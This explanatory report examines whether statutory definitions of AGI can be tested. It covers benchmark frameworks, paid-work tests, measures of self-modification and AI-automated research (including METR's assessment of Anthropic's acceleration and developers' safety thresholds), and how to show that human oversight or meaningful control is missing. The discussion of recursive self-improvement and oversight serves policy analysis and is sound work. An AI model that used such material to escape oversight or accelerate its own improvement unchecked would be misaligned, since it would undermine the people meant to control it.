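In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their scores show how uneven a system's abilities can be. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. It received 7 for reasoning, 6 for auditory processing, 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 3 for speed, and 0 for long-term memory storage.

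Whether GPT-5 met the standard in "most" domains depends on the pass mark. It had full marks in two domains, more than half marks in five, and at least 4 out of 10 in eight. It scored zero in long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new information. S. 2938 specifically mentions tasks related to learning, so a court would have to decide whether the bill requires that ability or mentions it only as an example.

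*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates the ten-domain scheme highly because its list of domains is fixed in advance. A developer can't pass by choosing afterwards the domains in which its system excels. However, the scheme does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because a very high score in one domain can hide the fact that another ability is missing entirely. The geometric mean that Chojecki uses would prevent this, but GPT-5's single zero would reduce its overall score to zero. That seems too harsh for a criterion that concerns only "most" domains.

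Reliability is another weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but not a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best material available at the time. This makes memorised answers less useful, but two laboratories could test the same system with different questions and disagree. Such disagreement is a more serious problem in a prosecution than in research.

In Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about total scores. They divide cognition into ten faculties, a different list from the psychologists' ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition,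 combine several of these.

Testers would give the same private tasks, instructions and tools to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, the percentage of these adults the system outperformed.

The same score can look quite different as a percentile and as a percentage of the median. Suppose human scores in a domain follow a bell curve around 100. A score of 110 is 110% of the median, but it beats about 75% of people if the standard deviation is 15, and about 98% if scores vary less and the standard deviation is 5. A statute that required a system to "match" people would need to state which scale applies.

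| | *Levels of AGI* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | No fixed list | Ten, from human ability tests | Ten faculties |
| Comparator | Mostly percentiles of skilled adults | A well-educated adult | A sample of adults with upper secondary education |
| Combining rule | Tasks mastered at a given level | Equal-weight average | None: a profile |
| Standard for generality | Share of tasks not fixed | 100% | No faculty behind people |

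Burnell and colleagues hold that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind people in even one faculty. As a legal definition of matching human performance, this rule would demand more of a machine than most people could manage. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a realistic correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in 11 would pass. The rule is still suitable for detecting weaknesses.

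The framework has no results for real systems yet, and its published profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for this purpose, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They would test whole systems, including their tools, because that is what people use. But if a system looks up a historical date, its answer shows that it can search the internet and reveals little about its memory.

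### Tests built on paid work

Another approach tests whether a system's work is as good as work that people are paid to do, without relying on theories of the mind. Brand and Burnham compared three such tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
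| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from banking, consulting and corporate law | 240, mostly with visual output |
| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Scoring | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI judge checks a list of facts | People compare the work with the freelancer's |
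| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

OpenAI built GDPval from occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output, choosing those in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* gives the first top score as 47%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, against professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% by February 2026. Models have improved since then, so 74% is best treated as a minimum for today's leading systems.

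The scores include ties, which can change the legal result. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%. If a law uses the phrase "match or exceed", the total is 71%, well over half, but if it uses only "exceed", ties don't count and 50% is just short of "most".

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares different models' work. The resulting ratings show which models are better but not whether any of them matches a person, so they could not determine whether a system meets the criterion in S. 2938.

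Mazeika et al. (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index in a paper of the same name. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the index's projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000, across 23 freelance fields. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another wanted a new arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Both figures are far below the averages, so a few large projects account for much of the work, but the index gives every project equal weight. A law about "most tasks" would need to state whether it counted tasks by number, hours or value.

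In the mid-2026 round in which Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the rise from the original 2.5% may come from a stronger test set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. Because the models and the set-up changed together, the totals don't show how much each contributed.

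Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among them, but this is weak evidence that the judgments are reliable, because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

Replacing the human judges with an AI judge would be cheaper but has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its total matched the human verdicts on older AI models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. To notice the flaw, a judge needs to open the 3D file in the right software, and AI judges are weak at that.

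The large gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index has several possible causes. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, whereas the index's freelance projects require drawings, video, sound and 3D design, at which models are weaker. Early tests on the index also limited models to one hour and little suitable software, although scores stayed near 4% after its developers relaxed both limits. Brand and Burnham also suggest project length as a cause, but this is less convincing given later results, in which models did no worse on projects that took people longer. For example, models still fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, so this finding suggests that the method may not extend from software to work in general.

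Both tests leave out much of what employees do. The system receives its instructions once, works alone and hands in a result, without questioning the client or dealing with a colleague's half-finished files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks, but do not take them as proof that AI could replace whole jobs. The tests can establish that a system matches professionals on the sampled tasks, but neither was designed to represent "most" human cognitive work. In early 2026, a regulator's choice between the two tests would largely have determined the result.

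### Could a regulator test a few domains and infer the rest?

Comparing a system with large samples of people in many domains would be slow and expensive. If the system's scores in different domains rise and fall together, a regulator might test a few domains and estimate the rest. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, estimates how much of the variation in scores a single underlying quantity could account for. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

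The pattern among AI models is often stronger. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study in which one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but warned that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed results from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, including GDPval, and found that the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

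These correlations make it possible to predict a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about three-quarters of the possible scores missing. Their method used scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to estimate the rest, with a median error of 3.93 points. The median error was 4.83 points when the method used five randomly chosen scores for 27 models released after the data used to make the predictions. Both figures slightly understate the error, because they count the scores the method already had as perfect predictions.

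An error of that size is acceptable to a company deciding which benchmarks to run, but less acceptable to a regulator when a score is close to a legal threshold. If the pass mark were 80 and the estimate 82, the regulator would have little idea whether the system's true score was above the mark.

A more basic problem is that a general factor describes differences between models, not how they compare with people. If twenty systems had the same uneven profile as the invented example above, and all improved steadily from one release to the next, their scores would rise together in all ten domains and one factor would explain nearly all the variation. Every system might still be far below the median adult in the same two domains. A regulator who tested only the strong domains could not detect those weaknesses from the correlations.

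Inference also works only for abilities that the existing benchmarks represent. Zhu left out economic benchmarks one at a time and found that a single index predicted 77% of the variation on them, while several factors predicted 81%. But the predictors still included the other economic benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of social cognition or long-term learning, and predicting those abilities from mathematics and coding would be much more speculative.

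The pattern may not be stable either. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. This result is tentative because the later group had only four models. The surrounding software also has an effect. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the first factor accounted for 73.7% of the variation when only the model changed, and 67.1% when the software changed as well.

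Zhu also found that the general factor closely tracks release date. Newer models score higher on nearly everything, which helps produce the correlations. If the law named five benchmarks, developers would have a reason to train for those five, and scores on them could stop predicting scores on other benchmarks. A short test could be a reasonable way to choose which systems to examine fully, but it would be weak evidence for a final ruling that a system matches people in domains nobody tested.

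### Does uneven ability make "general" meaningless?

Some people object that a system that excels at mathematics but can't remember last week's conversation has no "general" ability to measure. The disagreement is partly about what "general" means. As Krakauer explains, psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlation between abilities, whereas legislators writing about AGI usually mean the number of things a system can do. A group of models can show a strong general factor even if every model in it has serious gaps.

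Unevenness makes any single score a poor summary, but a law can still set a standard that combines several abilities. Laws already do this for people, whose abilities are also uneven. A learner driver in Britain must pass an eyesight check, a theory test and a road test, and excellent steering can't make up for failing to read a number plate. The US armed forces' qualification test instead combines four sections on words and mathematics into one percentile, so a strong section can compensate for a weak one. Federal law limits how many recruits may score below the 31st percentile. The EU has avoided designing such a composite by treating training compute as a sign of generality, and OpenAI and Microsoft addressed AGI in a clause of their contract.

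A test for an AI system has to check many more abilities than a test for a person. An examiner can pass a driver after less than an hour on the road because nearly every adult has many abilities that the test never checks, such as realising that a child may follow a ball into the street. Nobody can assume that an AI system has these abilities.

Tests for people also have a specific purpose. The driving test focuses on abilities that prevent crashes, while a definition based on "most domains or tasks" counts musical judgement as much as planning. If legislators worry about systems that people can't control, they could name the abilities that would make such a system dangerous and set a minimum for each. Poor hearing would then not exempt a system that could plan, persuade and operate computers as well as a professional.

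Courts have also dealt with uncertainty in composite scores. Florida once refused to consider further evidence of intellectual disability from prisoners facing execution if their IQ score was above 70. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down that rule because it did not account for the test's margin of error. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71 on one test, and the Court held that a person this close to the cutoff must be able to present other evidence, such as how well they cope with daily life. A developer whose system scored just above a statutory threshold could make a similar argument, and would probably ask the court to consider what the system does in actual use.

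## Can self-improvement be measured?

"Self-improvement" can mean that a system changes itself while it works, that AI does the research behind the next system, or that improvements build on one another. Testers can detect self-modification by running the system and examining what it changed. The effect of AI on the speed of research is harder to measure, because it depends on the company as well as the model. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. It is still unclear whether such improvements build on one another.

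### Self-modification, automated research and compounding

**Self-modification** means that a system changes its own code, instructions, stored notes or weights while it runs. A model's weights usually stay fixed while customers use it, but an agent can write itself a new tool after failing at a task and keep using it. The third characteristic in S. 2938 describes this ability, and S. 5493 lists it as a precursor.

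Testers can measure the benefit of self-modification by comparing the system with an unchanged copy, as in Chojecki's self-revision score. Lu (2026) did this in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* with small programs that learned hidden yes/no rules by questioning a teacher that always answered correctly. One program kept revising its method of choosing questions, and another did not. After the usual kind of problem changed, the revising program had established the answers for 50% of likely inputs, averaged over the learning process, compared with 9% for the unchanged one. A simpler program that chose each question from the current examples did better still and used fewer resources. Self-modification can therefore be real and useful without being the best way to improve. S. 2938 covers a system that can "change or improve" its functions, so a change with no benefit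 might be enough for that part of the criterion.

**Automated research** means that AI does the work that produces a successor, such as writing training code and designing experiments. The model doing this work does not have to alter itself, because the result is a different model. S. 5493 describes this in its first precursor, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development (R&D).

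It is unclear how much of the work AI must do before it "automates" research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, considers full automation, in which an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement, and puts the chance of this at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The bill's sponsors seem to mean partial automation, since their press release, as Reason points out, described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that standard, leading systems met the criterion before the bill existed, but they may not meet it for years if it requires full automation.

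**Compounding** means that an improvement speeds up later research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of making progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this as a ratio:

R = (χ × a) / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain survives, leaving 6%. If further advances also become 8% harder to find, R is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect fades from one generation to the next. If faster review raises the surviving share to 90%, R is about 1.1 and the effect grows.

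In Burtsev's basic model, extra computers or staff can speed up progress without changing R. Progress can therefore be rapid without compounding, and it can also start to compound before anyone notices an acceleration. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to follow several generations of AI and estimate both the gain and the growing difficulty, neither of which a rising benchmark score measures.

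Improvements may also compound across an industry even if they do not compound within any one company. If each improvement leads to further improvements 70% as large in the laboratory that made it and 40% as large in a rival that learns from it, the total is 110%, although neither laboratory would reach 100% alone. A legal test for whether a particular system recursively improves itself could miss this.

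*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise discusses AI-assisted research, feedback loops and recursive self-improvement separately. The distinction is less clear in the bills. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would target recursive self-improvement, but S. 5493, which he cited as its model, mainly restricts automated research.

| Meaning | Where it appears | What would show it |
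|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | S. 2938; one precursor in S. 5493 | A comparison with an unchanged copy |
| Automated research | Another precursor in S. 5493 | Research tasks, plus records of a company's progress with and without AI |
| Compounding | Neither bill defines it | Estimates of gain and difficulty over several generations of AI |

### What research tasks can show

The most direct test of an AI system's research ability is to give it and human experts the same research problem. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) did this with seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored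 twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested code much faster but gained less from extra time. A regulator using RE-Bench could therefore have found the same agents better or worse than human experts, depending on the time limit it chose.

RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, but companies run similar tests internally. In one, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was warning that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", or stop registering further gains. Evaluators can use a saturated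 test to tell that a model has passed a threshold, but not how far beyond it the model is.

RE-Bench and Anthropic's speed test both use preselected problems with results that are easy to measure. Other parts of research, such as designing new evaluations, have no ready measure. Models did badly at designing evaluations in METR's November 2026 update. S. 5493 does not specify how much of the "process" a system must be able to take over.

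### Why faster tasks need not make research much faster

A model that runs one task 52 times faster speeds up a laboratory's work by less than that, because the rest of the work still takes time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half for programming and analysis and half for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times faster, those 50 days shrink to 5, and the project takes 55 days, which makes it 1.8 times faster. If nine-tenths of the work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which makes it 5.3 times faster.

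The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how much faster that share becomes.

| Share of the work made ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Limit if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

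The last column shows how bottlenecks limit the overall speedup. If AI speeds up only half of the original work, it can at most double the pace, even if it does that half instantly.

The same calculation helps to interpret companies' figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If writing code had taken 30% of an engineer's time, writing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.4 times as fast.

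Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps take as long as before, but AI may shorten those too. In the 100-day project, suppose AI also chose experiments so well that the laboratory needed only half as many. The 50 days of waiting would fall to 25, and the overall speed-up would be 3.3 times instead of 1.8. Real laboratories might gain less, since some large training runs can't be replaced by smaller ones.

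S. 5493 gives no figure for "greatly accelerate". The words apply to the "process" of AI research and development, so a tenfold gain in programming alone should not count unless it makes the whole process much faster. A court could easily call a 5.3-fold speed-up "great". If the speed-up were 1.8-fold, a prosecutor could point out that a year's progress now takes less than seven months, while a developer could reply that faster computers and larger research teams have had comparable effects before.

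### Trials of how much AI speeds up people

A trial can directly compare work done with and without AI. METR (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

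The result applies to AI tools from early 2025 and to developers who knew their code unusually well, so it is weak evidence about the speed-up in 2026. The error in the developers' estimates matters more for the law. They got the direction of the effect wrong even after doing the work, which is a reason to be cautious about any staff survey.

In its follow-up trial, METR (2026) found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But this trial had a different problem, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated its effect. METR decided to change the trial's design.

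Surveys avoid this difficulty but are less trustworthy. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since.

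Staff estimates also depend on what "more productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a precise definition, in which AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be just as happy with no AI and technical employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. The article considered a fourfold gain very unlikely by that standard. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by about 1.6 times.

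### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

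The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. The index places models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, so it can estimate a model's score even if the model has not taken every test. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To look for an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores up to a certain date and another to later scores, then divide the second slope by the first.

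Anthropic's scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on how analysts handle the data. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

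The estimate also depends on whether analysts can see unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

The index can miss progress in research ability too. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an internal system, "Model 2", as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the AECI put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress, and guesses that Anthropic had not given it the broad range of skills that the index measures. A model specialised in AI research could greatly speed up a laboratory's work while scoring barely higher on a general index.

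METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

If the pace of research doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore multiplied the pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. A statute based on how much AI accelerates research should use 1.7 rather than the headline figure of 2.

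Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, in addition to those used to train a finished model. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more computers for research. If the extra computers account for half of a doubling, AI's own effect falls to about 1.3 times. But if Anthropic bought them only because AI had made its researchers more productive, their effect could reasonably count as an indirect result of AI. The word "accelerate" leaves unclear whether indirect effects count.

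**What does a doubling imply about researchers?** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than two times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
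2. Better methods come from both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing available for experiments stays on its old path, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is a tenfold speed-up in labour.

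Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12. The agreement is suggestive, but the trial of open-source developers showed how unreliable such reports can be. The second step also relies on a formula in which labour can partly make up for scarce computing. With this formula, a tenfold gain in labour speeds up the discovery of methods by 3.2 times, whereas Amdahl's law with half of the work unaffected gives 1.8. If Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew, a smaller gain in labour would explain the same progress. In the same laboratory in the same month, researchers could thus be working ten times faster, methods improving three times faster and models improving twice as fast, and "greatly accelerate" could refer to any of these.

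Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't examine why METR found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

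METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks has accelerated, but it is less certain that AI is the main cause. A doubling over one year also cannot show whether the improvements compound.

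### Where AI companies set their own thresholds

Leading developers have published safety frameworks that name levels of research ability that require stronger precautions. These levels are the closest existing equivalents to a legal threshold for "greatly accelerate". The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, as Cotra describes it, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

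| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acceleration | Overall progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | "Critical": a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | AI progress accelerates "substantially" |
| Compared with | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
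| Threshold for ability | None in Cotra's account | "High": like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | Able to do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| How the company decides | Judges its observed or expected progress and the likely cause | An internal safety group reviews test results and advises the leadership, which decides | Compares test results with lower "alert thresholds", then assesses further |

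If AI made a laboratory's progress three times as fast, the speed-up would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's, which is fivefold. It would probably count as a substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's framework, which gives no number. In the 100-day example, the overall speed-up of 1.8 is just below the lowest numerical threshold, and 5.3 is just above the highest.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for what a model could do, and research tasks can help testers assess these. OpenAI has tested models on reproducing published research and on matching code changes made by its own staff, and Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench. These tests can give early warning, but neither company can use them to confirm an acceleration threshold, because that requires a record of how fast its models improved.

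Results close to a threshold are hard to judge, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. In August its public Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

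On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. That week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

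Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Anthropic's threshold refers to a time before AI contributed much, but METR compared the latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when developers were already using AI. If AI had already raised the pace by 10% in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 relative to it would be about 2.1 relative to the pace without AI, which would meet the threshold.

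A company can respond to this uncertainty by taking precautions early, because it doesn't have to prove that it has crossed the threshold. But a criminal court applying S. 5493 would have to reach a verdict from the same evidence.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

If a university group with eight AI chips and a large AI company with hundreds of thousands had the same model, it would get the same score on RE-Bench in both places. But it could speed up the company's research much more, because the company can run the experiments that the model proposes. A law that refers to a system's "capacity" to accelerate research would therefore have to specify the resources available to its user. Otherwise, the same model could meet the criterion at the company but not at the university.

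METR based its estimate on evidence from Anthropic's files: the dates and scores of internal models, the compute given to each kind of work, staff numbers and records of AI use. An outside tester with access only to the model could not reconstruct this evidence. A regulator would need the power to demand it, and METR's redactions suggest that companies will resist publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic. Companies' own summaries are a poor substitute, because a company has a reason to report a large speed-up when it is selling shares and a small one when it is facing prosecution.

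Even complete records show only what happened with AI, so an investigator also needs to estimate what would have happened without it. The earlier trend is one possible guide, but staff, computing and methods have all changed since. A formula like Cotra's can separate the causes, but its result depends on assumptions about how labour and computing combine. Randomised trials are more convincing for single tasks, but METR's developers were already reluctant to take part, and a company racing its rivals is very unlikely to give up AI for a year to provide a comparison.

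A more practical trial would give each new model to half of a company's research teams for the first six weeks. The teams would still share code and results, so some of the benefit would reach the other half and the trial would underestimate the effect. It would also measure only the improvement over the previous model, which the other teams would still be using. AI as a whole could be doubling the pace of research while the newest model added only 10% to what its predecessor provided. S. 5493 prohibits individual systems, so a developer could argue that no single model "greatly" accelerates anything. To prevent that, the statute would have to specify whether the comparison is with the previous model or with no AI at all.

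## Can a test show that human oversight is missing?

Testing an AI system alone can't show that human oversight is missing, because oversight also depends on the people around the system. The same AI agent can work under close supervision in one office and "without significant human oversight" in another, to use the wording of the 2019 US defence act.

An investigator can learn more by examining the people and the machine together. The right evidence depends on which fact the law concerns.

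| Fact | Main evidence | Legal text that concerns it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can act without a person | A trial of the system alone | CCW characterisation of autonomous weapons |
| A person is able to control the system | A trial of the system with its operators, displays and stop mechanism | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| A person does control the system | Records of actual use | US defence act for 2019 |

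In the CCW's final wording, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, an autonomous weapon is capable of engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Testers can check that capability on a test range. But if the weapon is part of a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change during a mission. An investigator might then struggle to establish who was operating the system when it fired.

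The CCW group dealt with supervision in separate paragraphs, and states disagreed just as strongly about those.

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

The British non-profit Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. It was concerned that a person could be present without controlling anything, for example by pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer recommended it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, sets out what the phrase requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user must have accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result. People must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

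The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more general meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

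Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine constantly. A drone that searches for tanks might meet the tracking condition if it reliably held fire when a crew surrendered, as its commander would want. Testers could stage a surrender to check this, though they would first have to know the commander's reasons. They would need to question people to check the tracing condition. A commander who thought the drone could recognise a surrender when it couldn't would fail that condition, even while operating the drone. The account does not specify how often a drone must respond correctly or how much a commander must understand.

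The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. In *Human-Machine Interaction* (2018), a working paper for the CCW group, the US government argued that no single level of judgment suits every situation. It also argued that control does not guarantee judgment, because an operator who could control every part of a weapon might still approve its recommendations by reflex. Conversely, a guided missile that nobody steers after launch may carry out its commander's decision more accurately than an unguided shell.

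Critics of the American phrase object that "appropriate" lets each government set its own standard. A commander could also exercise judgment before a launch and then have no way to act on a change of mind.

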